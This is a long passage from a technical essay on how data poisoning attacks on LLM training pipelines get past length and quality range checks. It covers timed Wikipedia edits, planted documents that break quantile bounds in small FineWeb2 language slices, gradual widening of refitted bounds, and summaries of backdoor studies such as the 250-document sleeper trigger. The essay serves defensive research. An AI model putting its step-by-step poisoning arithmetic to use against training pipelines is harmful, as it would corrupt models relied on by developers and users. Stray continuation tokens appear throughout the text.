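Treating a large difference between the bounds from the two sources as a sign of tampering would catch a crude attack on a mean-based rule, but probably not an attack on a quantile bound. Without tampering, the two quantile bounds already differ by 600 words (850 and 1,450), and 300 planted documents can raise the higher one by only 290, to 1,740. Comparing this year's gap with last year's would be more sensitive, but only if the web text had not changed for other reasons.

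For small languages, the reference data may also be bad, as FineWeb2's lists of common words showed. Dagbani has about a million speakers and few websites, but language identification assigned it two terabytes of text. Penedo and colleagues found that most of this was English and German. The filter for common words removed very little of it because the Dagbani list contained English words. Editors of small Wikipedias often copy articles from the English version to translate later, and the program that built the list had counted the words in those articles too.

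Penedo and colleagues fixed this by first cleaning the reference data. They removed notes and reference sections, articles in an unexpected script, and articles that their classifier labelled as English with more than 70% confidence. With the new word list, the filter removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani text. Well-meaning editors had made the filter almost useless without intending to, by leaving unfinished pages in its reference data, so an attacker could probably do the same without much difficulty.

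In many languages, Wikipedia is not separate from the corpus. In the finished FineWeb2, 1,320 of the 1,868 combinations of language and script get more than half of their documents from websites related to Wikipedia or the Bible. An attacker who edits Wikipedia in such a language could influence both the bound and the documents it is used to check.

### Wikipedia is open to attackers too

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, so the safety of bounds taken from Wikipedia depends on its editors. Vandalism on the large Wikipedias usually disappears quickly, but training pipelines read a snapshot, a copy of all articles that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a regular schedule. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker who can predict when the copying program will reach an article can change the article just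 before. The snapshot then keeps the change even if editors undo it within minutes.

The attacker assumed so far can add records but cannot alter other people's. On Wikipedia, an attacker can also lengthen, shorten or spoil existing articles, and each such edit replaces a normal value in the reference data with an abnormal one.

The number of records also matters. Suppose a language has 1,000 Wikipedia articles and a million web pages. To control a bound at the 90th percentile, an attacker would have to add about 111,000 web pages, but only about 111 articles, or tamper with 100 existing ones. Taking the bound from Wikipedia therefore protects it only if editors or engineers are at least a thousand times better at noticing bad articles than a crawler is at avoiding bad pages. This is plausible for English or German. But on a Wikipedia with a handful of active editors, new articles could stay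 up for years, so the attacker would not need to time them.

Several countermeasures make timed edits harder. The publisher can copy the articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when a given article will be copied, or give editors time to review recent changes before releasing the snapshot. An engineer who uses the snapshot can take the latest version of each article that stood unchanged for, say, a month. The engineer can also compute the bounds from several snapshots and take the median, since a short-lived edit would then have to be in most of them to succeed. None of these measures stops an edit that other editors never notice.

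A safer reference is a random sample of the corpus that people have checked by hand. It matches the corpus in content and age, and an attacker can influence it only with planted documents that the checkers mistake for good ones. It does not have to be large. If the upper bound is the 90th percentile of 1,000 checked documents, the filter will usually reject between 8% and 12% of the good documents. At one minute per document, checking them takes about 17 hours for one language. Doing this for all 1,868 language-script combinations in FineWeb2 would take about 31,000 hours, and many of them have fewer than 1,000 documents.

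## The case that range checks do not stop a deliberate attacker

The rules for setting bounds all aim to keep a bound close to where clean data would put it, but sceptics object that an attacker may not need to move the bound. A range check limits one measured value, and a record can harm a model while all its measured values are normal. Such a record would pass even a perfectly placed bound computed from hand-checked records.

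### A false page with normal measurements

An attacker could copy an accurate 400-word article that gives a painkiller's maximum daily dose as 4 tablets and change the 4 to an 8. The false article would have the same number of words, lines and characters as the true one, the same punctuation and the same amount of repetition. A range check on any of these metrics would therefore accept both articles or reject both.

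Perplexity does change, but only slightly. Suppose the article has 500 tokens and a language model gives the false digit a tenth of the probability of the true one. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so, ignoring any effect on later tokens, it rises by a factor of

$$10^{1/500}\approx 1.005.$$

A perplexity of 20 would become 20.1. Two accurate articles on the same subject could easily differ by more than that.

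In the slice of 10,000 documents, the attacker could plant 300 articles of this kind, each about 400 words long. All 300 would pass a length check based on the observed extremes, a quantile, the median, a hand-set limit or clean reference data. A program that removes near-duplicates might catch lightly edited copies, but the attacker can write new text. (Whether the articles change what the model learns also depends on how many documents such an attack needs.)

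A planted record can therefore pass because the bound is in the wrong place or because the metric is unrelated to the harm. An engineer can find out which by setting the bound from clean data alone and checking the record again. If the record now fails, the original bound was wrong, and a more robust rule for setting it or a better-protected data source would help. If the record still passes, the metric is the problem, and a bound tight enough to reject the record would also discard good records with similar values. The false dose calls for a different metric, such as agreement with a trusted medical reference.

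### Five filters on e-mails, reviews and images

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) ran an early systematic test of this view on small classifiers in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They tested five methods of data sanitization, the removal of abnormal-looking records before training. Each method uses its own metric to score every example, then removes the highest-scoring 5% of each class, so each is a range check with a quantile bound at β = 5%.

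| Filter | Metric | Effect on the damage |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | distance from the class centre, as in the sphere check | essential, since damage is otherwise unlimited |
| Slab | same as in the earlier slab check | a few percentage points less error |
| Loss | how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example | a few points less error on Enron |
| SVD | how far the example lies outside the main directions of variation | almost none |
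| k-NN | distance to the fifth-nearest example | almost none |

The attacker could add examples numbering 3% of the clean ones (2.9% of all records) and choose their contents and labels. The attacker also knew the clean data, the test examples and the training procedure. After filtering, the defender trained a support vector machine, the same kind of linear classifier Steinhardt and colleagues had used. Koh and colleagues ran the filters one at a time and judged each attack by its result against the filter that limited the damage most.

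| Dataset | Test error without attack | Test error with 3% planted |
|---|---|---|
| Enron e-mails | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish images | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 images | 1% | almost unchanged |

The Enron training set has 4,137 e-mails, so 3% is about 124 planted examples. About 41 were enough to raise the error to 13%.

At this planted share, the main problem was the metrics the checks used rather than the bounds set on them. Koh and colleagues compared two attackers. One treated the accepted region as fixed, as if the defender had computed it from clean data, and the other also took into account how the planted examples would shift it. The second attacker raised the error on Enron by only a few percentage points more than the first, so most of the damage came from examples within the original bounds.

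Exploiting movement in the bounds made more difference when the attacker could plant more examples. When the attacker could add examples equal to 30% of the clean data in MNIST-1-7, an attack that treated the bounds as fixed raised the error by 1.1 percentage points, while one that exploited their movement raised it by 7.5.

As in the earlier experiments with true centres, the handwritten digits held up well and the film reviews did not. One likely reason is the number of values that describe each example, which is 784 for a digit and 89,527 for a review. Suppose there are d values, each independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean example then lies about √d from the centre, because its squared distance is the sum of d terms that average 1. An L2 filter that keeps ordinary examples has to allow this distance in any direction. If a planted share ε uses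 all of it in the same direction, the mean moves by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

If 2.9% of the records are planted, they can shift the average by about 0.8 standard deviations when each example has 784 values, and by almost 9 when it has 89,527. Real word counts are neither independent nor normal, so these figures only illustrate the trend. Still, a limit that looks strict for each example can permit a large combined effect. Koh and colleagues doubted for a similar reason that better outlier detectors would solve the problem. Even if the defender has a perfect model of the clean data, an attacker can skew the averages of many ordinary distributions.

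The experiment is limited as evidence about text because each planted e-mail was a list of word counts, which need not correspond to any grammatical message. A person might therefore have spotted it. The result is also limited to linear classifiers, and Koh and colleagues left open whether their attacks would work on neural networks.

### An image filter close to chance

Two years later, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, tested a different kind of attack on neural networks that classify images. The attacker wanted the trained network to misclassify one particular image and otherwise work normally. The attacker could make small changes to a limited share of the training images but could not change their labels. The attacker also knew the type of network but not its random starting values. On the CIFAR-10 image collection, with 1% of the images altered, the attack succeeded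 in 90% of trials against one common network.

In the filtering test, the attacker altered 4% of CIFAR-10, and an outlier filter then removed the most unusual images. The table gives averages over six runs.

| | 10% filtered out | 20% filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Planted images removed by the filter | 248 | 467 |
| Planted images removed by chance | 200 | 400 |
| Clean images removed by the filter | 252 | 533 |
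| Clean images removed by chance | 300 | 600 |

The chance figures imply that the filter examined 5,000 images, 2,000 of them planted, which is consistent with a single class of CIFAR-10. Filtering out 10% left 1,752 planted images and reduced their share of the class only from 40% to 39%. Filtering out 20% reduced it to 38%.

With 40% of the class planted, an attacker could have controlled almost any bound computed from it. But a better bound would have made little difference here, because the metric again failed to separate planted images from clean ones. The planted images were only slightly more unusual, so a stricter cut-off removed both kinds in almost the same proportions. The attacker in this experiment altered existing images, which someone who can only add records cannot do.

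### Damage within the normal range of a table

*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAVAGE, a program that searches for the pattern of errors in tabular data that harms a model most. SAVAGE can blank out values, change labels or drop rows within a chosen group of people. It treats the whole pipeline, including any automatic data cleaning, as a black box.

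In one test, the pipeline predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. An automated cleaning tool handled the missing values before training. Zhu and colleagues measured the model's performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Rows with a missing value | AUC, worst of 100 random patterns | AUC, pattern found by SAVAGE |
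|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.42 |

Random gaps did no further harm even when they affected half the rows, but carefully chosen gaps in a tenth of the rows ruined the model. In a separate test on medical data, SAVAGE found a pattern that affected people with diabetes who had no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. Their records would have taught the model that such people can have the disease.

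Zhu and colleagues did not test range checks, but their altered data would pass a check against each column's original minimum and maximum. Blanking a value or dropping a row cannot push any remaining value outside that range, and a changed label is still a valid label. A rule on the share of missing values might catch the blanks, but it would not catch changed labels, which did more damage for the same share of affected rows.

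This attacker is also more powerful than one who can only add records. The study therefore supports the claim that normal values can be harmful more strongly than the claim that an outsider could cause this much harm.

### Planted text in pretraining filters

The filters for language-model training data are closest to the range checks in the example slice. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a test of such filters on web pages with planted comments. The first stage used blocklists of web addresses and limits on document length, word length, symbols and repetition. The second required an English-language probability above 0.65 and at least two common words. The third used a classifier to score text quality.

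About 28.8% of the pages with planted comments passed the first stage, 40.4% passed the second and 47.1% passed the third. If each percentage is a share of the pages that reached that stage, about 5.5% of the pages passed all three.

The first stage removed 71% of the pages with planted comments, but similar filters removed 76% of all pages in the web crawl described in *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on the training of an openly documented language model. The pipelines and pages differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that a planted comment made a page more likely to fail. This is unsurprising because the metrics describe the whole page, and a 50-word comment on a 1,000-word page raises the word count by only 5%.

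*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compares collections of poisoned text from published attacks with clean versions of the same collections. The figures show how many percentage points more often the poisoned version survived.

| Poisoned collection | Complete pipelines | Single filters run one after another |
|---|---|---|
| SUDO, aimed at a language model with safety training | −5.9 to +6.4 | +4.6 |
| TrojanPuzzle, aimed at a model that completes code | −3.3 to 0.0 | 0.0 |
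| Reviews with a hidden trigger, aimed at a classifier | 0.0 | −3.4 |

Survival rates for the poisoned and clean versions differ by at most 6.4 points, and in some pipelines the poisoned version survived more often. The 3.4-point loss for the reviews came entirely from a perplexity filter, which reacted to the rare word used as the trigger. That filter therefore gave a little information about the attack, but the published pipelines in the test leave it out.

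The same study scored text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupted text, with a quality classifier used to build the DCLM training corpus. The classifier scored 42.6% of the poisoned text above the threshold for keeping a document, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from an unfiltered crawl. The figure for real pages is low because unfiltered crawls contain a lot of junk. The poisoned text scored well because it was well written, even though its content was wrong.

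In these tests, the developers had already fixed the cut-offs, so the poisoned text could not have moved them. It passed the filters because their metrics describe a text's form and are weak indicators of whether it is true or safe.

*Winter Soldier* (2025) reports a contrary result for texts planted to teach a language model a secret response, which would let a dataset's owner later prove that someone had trained on the data. A standard quality classifier rated every planted text as low quality, so a developer could have removed them all. However, the researchers had not tried to disguise the texts and expected that further work could make them harder to spot.

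### What the bounds still achieve

Defenders of range checks can accept much of this and still want the checks. They mainly argue that bounds limit how far each record can shift a model. Without an upper bound, for instance, 300 planted documents of 163,000 words each raise the average length in the example slice from about 670 words to 5,500. With a bound of 8,100 words, 300 planted documents can raise it to at most about 890.

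The experiments support this argument where the metric is relevant to the task. On MNIST-1-7, Koh and colleagues planted examples equal to 1% of the clean ones, which raised the error to 4% without the slab filter but had little effect with it. For e-mails and reviews, the bounds limited the damage but still allowed a lot of it.

A developer can also limit the influence of each record during training. Koh and colleagues note that if a program could directly minimise the number of errors, an attacker who controlled a share ε of the data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the training set. An attacker with 3% of the data could then add at most 3.1 percentage points, far below the 21 points added on Enron. Finding such a model can be computationally very hard, so programs usually minimise a loss with no upper limit for a single example.

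Geiping and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which adds noise to the training steps to reduce the effect of individual examples. It cut the attack's success rate to below 15%, but only with a loss of more than 20% in accuracy on ordinary images.

Defenders also argue that range checks make attacks harder. They do stop careless ones. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, and the undisguised texts in *Winter Soldier* would not have survived a quality classifier. Secrecy also helped, but with only one of the five filters. The loss filter reduced the damage considerably when the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker expected.

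Range checks can add little work for a capable attacker. The fastest attack on Enron took 27 seconds on two processor cores to reach an error of 17%. At the 28.8% survival rate for planted comments, an attacker who wants 100 pages to pass the first stage has to plant comments on about 350. Posting the 250 extra comments would hardly deter someone who can automate the work.

Defenders of range checks can most safely claim that the checks catch accidental errors. Length filters removed about 40% of the documents in the crawl behind *Olmo 3*, and symbol filters removed about 22%. Penedo and colleagues also found that models did better when their training data was filtered. Koh and colleagues consider outlier detectors well suited to errors that arise independently of one another, such as random noise.

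But many accidental errors are not independent. Zhu and colleagues examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns. For 91% of these columns, they could use the other columns to predict with high accuracy which values were missing. They also give the example of medical records in which a "low-risk" flag leads doctors to order fewer laboratory tests. A range check on such a table would detect a misplaced decimal point in a test result, but not the absence of tests that were never ordered.

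## How much of the data behind one bound an attacker can hold

A bound at the 99th percentile fails once planted records make up 1% of the data behind it. Tukey's fences fail at 25% and the median-and-MAD rule at 50%. To choose between these rules, an engineer needs a rough estimate of the share an attacker could control, which depends heavily on what the engineer counts.

### Records in the slice, not tokens in the corpus

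FineWeb2 contains about 5 billion documents. If an attacker added 250 more, the planted documents would make up 0.000005% of the dataset, far too little to break even a 99th-percentile bound. But the pipeline computes separate bounds for each language. The attacker could put all 250 documents into a language with 1,000 clean ones, where they would make up 20% of that language's data.

Published poisoning rates also need converting, because many researchers measure them in tokens. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, measures the poisoning rate as a share of tokens, not documents. A token share makes sense for studying what a model learns, but a quantile or a median counts every record once, whatever its length. The 300 planted documents in the example slice are always 3% of the records, but they contain 0.2% of the slice's words if each has 50 words and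 88% if each has 163,000.

An attacker can add a lot of text without gaining much influence over a robust bound. Anthropic points out that someone who could guarantee that one poisoned web page was included in the training data could make that page bigger. This would add more poisoned text, but the page would still count as a single record.

### The near-constant number of documents

Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need that much. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

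The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain phrase, called the trigger. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Each planted document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

The experiments used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, all trained from scratch. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. Some additional configurations varied the amount of clean data, and each configuration was run three times, for a total of 72 models.

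Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack did not succeed with 100 planted documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

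The number of planted documents also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other settings. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a smaller dataset, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

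These behaviours are simple, and Anthropic says the pattern may not hold for more complex ones or for larger models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

The result suggests that an attacker may need only a few hundred documents. That is too few to noticeably move a robust bound computed from a large slice, so the documents would have to pass the existing checks. The same number could control the bound if the slice is small.

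### Why 250 is not a universal number

Later experiments found that other behaviours need more planted data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the dataset, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. Even 750 failed in a dataset where they made up 49%. Backdoors commonly took hold from about 1,000 examples.

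*Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a different fine-tuning attack, whose effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples had the same effect as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. An attacker who holds that share of a dataset would also have enough to break every quantile bound discussed so far, as well as Tukey's fences.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behaviour during pretraining and then gave the models clean post-training. In one run with 2,500 planted documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the behaviour appeared on only 1.4% of the test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as much planted text, it appeared on 20%.

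Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, assuming the percentage refers to tokens. The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues contained 420,000. The two attacks are almost the same size in tokens, but the first would add ten times as many records to the data behind a bound.

### What reaches a web corpus

An attacker also has to get the documents into the data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often comments on other people's web pages would get in. Of 181,857 pages in a recent Common Crawl sample, 3.4% had a comment section that the researchers could detect. They inserted comments into stored copies, not live websites. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed all the filters. Together, these figures give an inclusion rate of 0.13%, so an attacker trying pages at random would need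 about 190,000 attempts to get 250 pages into the finished corpus.

An attacker would need fewer attempts to influence a bound if the pipeline computes it after text extraction but before filtering, because planted pages would count even if the filters later removed them. If the attacker commented wherever possible, about 2.4% of pages would carry a planted comment at that stage, and 250 such pages would take about 10,000 attempts. However, a short comment barely changes the length of a long page, so pages the attacker writes from scratch would move most bounds further.

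A reference dataset can be easier for an attacker to alter than the web as a whole. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. If that meant 6.5% of the articles, a bound meant to remove 10% of Wikipedia could remove only 3.7% of the unaltered articles. The bound would still work, but it would be much looser than intended.

Some people already plant text for AI crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* traces the output of Poison Fountain, which supplies deliberately corrupted text, and of Nepenthes and Iocaine, two tarpits that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The researchers found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses that users had disclosed on Reddit. They also found one Nepenthes page in the finished FineWeb dataset.

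So a handful of sites can get hundreds of planted documents into a crawl, more than the 250 used in the backdoor experiment. Far fewer may survive curation. In the study's tests, only 16.4% of the tarpit text survived, but 91.9% did when the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. The people who run these tools want to obstruct crawlers or spoil training data, and nothing in the study suggests they are trying to move a filter's bounds. Data poisoning made up only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions that users discussed or reported in the Reddit communities devoted to the conflict over AI.

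### 250 documents in a slice of FineWeb2

About three quarters of the slices in FineWeb2 have 1,000 documents or fewer. Penedo and colleagues count 1,868 slices in the finished dataset, each a combination of language and script. Of these, 1,226 have over 100 documents, 474 have over 1,000 and 203 have at least 10,000.

If an attacker added 250 documents to a slice with N clean ones, the planted share would be

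$$\varepsilon=\frac{250}{N+250}.$$

The attacker's share of the data is 2.4% with 10,000 clean documents, 20% with 1,000 and 71% with 100. The table shows the upper length bound, in words, under each rule if all the planted documents are very long and the clean ones have the same length distribution as in the example slice. "Breaks" means that the attacker can push the bound as high as they like.

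| Rule | Breakdown point | No attack | 10,000 clean (2.4% planted) | 1,000 clean (20% planted) | 100 clean (71% planted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed maximum | one record | 18,000 | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | one record | 8,100 | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| Quantile bound, β = 1% | 1% | 4,130 | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| Quantile bound, β = 5% | 5% | 2,090 | 2,800 | breaks | breaks |
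| Trimmed rule, 5% at each end | 5% | 8,100 | 9,800 | breaks | breaks |
| Quantile bound, β = 10% | 10% | 1,450 | 1,670 | breaks | breaks |
| Tukey's upper fence | 25% | 6,000 | 6,800 | 39,000 | breaks |
| Median plus three scaled MADs | 50% | 8,100 | 9,100 | 35,000 | breaks |
| Mean or median rule, from clean reference data | cannot break | 8,100 | 8,100 | 8,100 | 8,100 |

With 10,000 clean documents, the choice of rule matters a lot, and several rules hold up well. With 1,000, only the fences and the MAD rule don't break, and their bounds are too loose to be of much use. With 100, the attacker holds most of the slice, so no formula based only on the slice's values can help.

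The mean-based rule is somewhat better than its entry for 10,000 documents suggests, because planted documents that all have the same extreme length pass only if they make up at least 10% of the data.

By the same arithmetic, a slice needs more than 24,750 clean documents to keep 250 planted ones from breaking a quantile bound with β = 1%. It needs more than 2,250 for β = 10%, more than 750 for Tukey's fences and more than 250 for the MAD rule. If all the bounds in FineWeb2 came from slices of the sizes Penedo and colleagues list, 250 planted documents would break a 10% quantile bound in at least 1,394 slices and the MAD rule in at least 642.

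These figures are calculated, not observed in an attack. The number 250 comes from an experiment that implanted gibberish, and an attacker who only wants to move a bound may need more or fewer documents. For instance, in a slice with 100 clean documents, 12 planted documents are enough to break a quantile bound with β = 10%.

The counts also describe FineWeb2 after filtering, but a pipeline that infers bounds from its own corpus does so before filtering, when the slices are larger. Many of FineWeb2's bounds come from Wikipedia rather than from its own corpus. The pipeline also removes near-duplicates before it filters. If it computes its statistics after removing them, 250 copies of one page would count as a single record, and the attacker would have to write 250 different pages.

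A program sorts pages by language, so the attacker also has to write text that the program assigns to the small language. The text may not need to be fluent, since the program assigned two terabytes of mostly English and German text to Dagbani.

The planted share can also rise without any new planting if clean pages disappear. *Anti-AI in the Wild* cites a finding that between 2023 and 2024, more than 28% of the most important and best-maintained sources in C4, an older web corpus, became fully closed to AI crawlers. If a slice lost 28% of its 1,000 clean documents, 250 planted ones would make up 26% of it instead of 20%, which would be enough to break Tukey's fences.

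### Slices that are mostly mislabelled

Even without an attack, the slices for many small languages contain bad data, and more than 90% of a slice can be misclassified text from a related larger language.

The cause is the difference in size between languages. Suppose a language accounts for a share x of all web pages. The classifier recognises a share r of its pages correctly (the recall) and wrongly assigns a share f of all other pages to it (the false-positive rate). The precision, or share of the resulting slice that is really in the language, is then

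$$\text{precision}=\frac{x\,r}{x\,r+(1-x)\,f}.$$

If one page in a million is in the language and the classifier recognises 95% of those pages, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 gives a precision of about 9%. The other 91% of the slice is in the wrong language, even though the classifier labels almost every page correctly.

Native speakers checked 2,000 random documents in each of three languages to test the word lists that Penedo and colleagues used against this problem.

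| Language | In the right language before word filtering | After word filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.10% | 27.21% |
| Bavarian | 69.45% | 94.90% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.75% | 4.14% |

The filter worked well for Bavarian, but most of the remaining documents in the other two slices were still in the wrong language.

Mislabelled documents reduce the planted share by making the slice larger. If 1,000 genuine documents make up 2.10% of a slice, the slice has about 47,600 documents, and 250 planted ones are only 0.5% of it. By the breakdown points, even a quantile bound with β = 1% would hold. But the bound would mostly describe text in the wrong language, and an engineer could easily mistake its stability for quality. It is therefore worth checking a sample to see how many existing records belong in the slice before asking how many an attacker could add.

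### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have planted records in a web corpus to move a filter's bound. The closest evidence comes from experiments on small classifiers by Steinhardt and colleagues and by Koh and colleagues, in which planted examples shifted the filters. The backdoor studies measured what models learned from planted data, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* measured how much planted text passes filters with fixed cut-offs. The FineWeb2 code and unfiltered data are public, so researchers could run the missing test without touching a live website. They could add documents to a copy of one language's data, recompute the thresholds and count how many good and bad documents are newly kept or removed.

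## What happens when bounds are recomputed as data arrive

Web corpora and business tables keep growing after an engineer sets their bounds. Because data change for legitimate reasons, a fixed bound eventually rejects good records. Refitting the bound to newer data adapts it to such changes, but every refit gives an attacker another chance to move it.

Tu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Validate by-History*, give an example that favours updating the bounds. A table of a website's daily traffic grows from 100,000 rows to 152,000, so an upper limit based on the first few days would soon raise an alarm every day. They also describe an error that favours keeping the bounds fixed. A Google program that recorded the age of web documents switched from days to hours, so a 30-day-old document was given an age of 720. A bound refitted to the new values would have accepted them.

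Once TensorFlow's validation library has generated a schema, it reuses that schema unchanged by default. Its developers suggest keeping the schema file under version control.

A natural compromise is to refit the bound only on records that passed the current check. A document of 163,000 words then cannot move the bound in one step. The effect of many refits depends on the rule used to set the bound.

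### Bounds that widen

Suppose a tool adds a margin of 10% of the observed range beyond each extreme, as ValidateX does. Before each refit, an attacker plants one record exactly at the upper bound. The record passes and becomes the new maximum, so the observed range grows by a factor of 1.1. The next margin is 10% of this larger range. After ten refits, the range has grown by a factor of

$$1.1^{10}\approx 2.6.$$

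In the example slice, the upper bound starts at 19,800 words. Ten refits and ten planted documents raise it to about 51,300. After 23 refits, a document of 163,000 words passes. That takes just over three weeks if the program refits daily, and almost two years if it refits monthly.

If the attacker can also push the metric downwards, they can plant a record at each end of the range. The range then grows by a factor of 1.2 per refit and is about six times as wide after ten refits.

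Taking logarithms protected the mean-based rule, but it makes this attack much faster because the margin becomes a fraction of the range of log lengths. The upper bound starts at about 38,500 words, and two planted documents raise it above 163,000 words.

### Quantile bounds that shrink

A quantile bound tightens each time a program refits it to filtered data. If the program removes documents above the 90th percentile, the 90th percentile of the remaining documents is lower, so the next round removes another 10% of them. Even without an attacker, 59% of the clean documents (0.9⁵) remain after five rounds.

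| Round | Clean documents accepted | Upper bound in words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1,450 |
| 2 | 81% | 970 |
| 3 | 73% | 740 |
| 4 | 66% | 600 |
| 5 | 59% | 510 |

The figures are the same whether the program filters one corpus five times or applies each new bound to a fresh batch of similar documents. An attacker who wants the filter to reject good documents can increase the rejections only slightly. If very short planted documents make up 3% of every batch, the share accepted in the fifth round falls from 59% to 58%.

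The bounds shrink because the rule discards a fixed share of the records at every refit. Bounds set three standard deviations either side of the mean, refitted in the same way to clean log lengths, settle at about 2.95 of the original standard deviations, which lowers the upper bound from 8,100 words to 7,700.

An engineer can stop a quantile bound from shrinking by computing it from all arriving records, including those that fail the check. Rejected planted records then also influence the next bound, so the usual breakdown point of 10% applies.

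### Early work on intrusion detection

Intrusion detection researchers met these problems long before anyone filtered web text for language models. Their detectors learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag whatever is far from it. Because normal traffic changes, operators have to retrain the detectors, and an attacker can send traffic that ends up in the training data. According to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, earlier research on poisoning had covered only simple anomaly detectors of this kind.

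In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues tried to clean training data that already contained attacks. They recorded 500 hours of traffic to three web hosts, divided the first 300 hours into three-hour windows, and trained a small model on each window. Each model then classified every packet in the next 100 hours as normal or abnormal. They removed the packets that too many models classified as abnormal and trained the final detector on the rest. They reasoned that most attacks are short and therefore affect few windows.

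The cleaning raised the share of attack packets detected by Anagram, a detector that learns short byte sequences, from 0% to 100% on all three hosts. False alarms stayed at or below 0.34% of normal packets. The detection rate of a second detector, Payl, improved less, from 0–64% to 61–87%.

The method depends on the attack being absent from most windows. When Cretu and colleagues put one attack packet in every window and the data for the final model, Anagram detected only 29% to 38% of attacks. Detection returned to 100% when the hosts exchanged models of the traffic they had rejected, because the other hosts had not been poisoned with the same attack.

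Voting by window also works for a range check. Suppose 10,000 documents arrive in 100 windows of 100 each, each window's bound is the length of its longest document, and a new document passes if it exceeds the bounds of at most 45 windows. An attacker then needs a very long document in each of 55 windows instead of one in the whole slice, but that is still only 0.55% of the documents. The clean bound also falls from 18,000 words to about 4,500, because the longest of 100 documents is usually much shorter than the longest of 10,000.

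Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied an attacker who corrupts a detector's training data before a later attack. Their detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns in how traffic varies across the links of a network. The attacker spent a week adding irregular traffic along one route so that the retrained detector would classify large swings there as normal, and then flooded that route.

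On data from Abilene, an American research network, the detector normally missed 4% of such floods, but it missed 24% after the attacker had increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%. A slower version of the attack, called "boiling frog", raised the volume by 5% each week and gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

Using more principal components did not help. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) followed up with a defence built on robust statistics. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) later examined poisoning of neural-network detectors that retrain as data arrive from industrial control systems.

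### How far a limited share can move the centre

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) presents a theory of gradual poisoning. The detector accepts a record if it lies within a fixed distance r of the mean of past records, and it updates the mean after each accepted record. The attacker knows the current mean and can only add records. The attacker's best strategy is to place every planted record at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction they want the mean to move.

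If the attacker controls all arriving data, the outcome depends on how much the detector remembers. A detector that keeps everything becomes harder to move, since each new record has less weight. Starting from n clean records, i planted ones can move the mean by at most

$$r\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

A detector that keeps only n records at a time never becomes harder to move. If it gives each new record a weight of 1/n, the mean moves by r × i/n. The table shows the results for n = 10,000.

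| Distance moved | Planted records needed, all data kept | Planted records needed, fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × r | 17,200 | 10,000 |
| 3 × r | 191,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 × r | 1.5 million | 50,000 |

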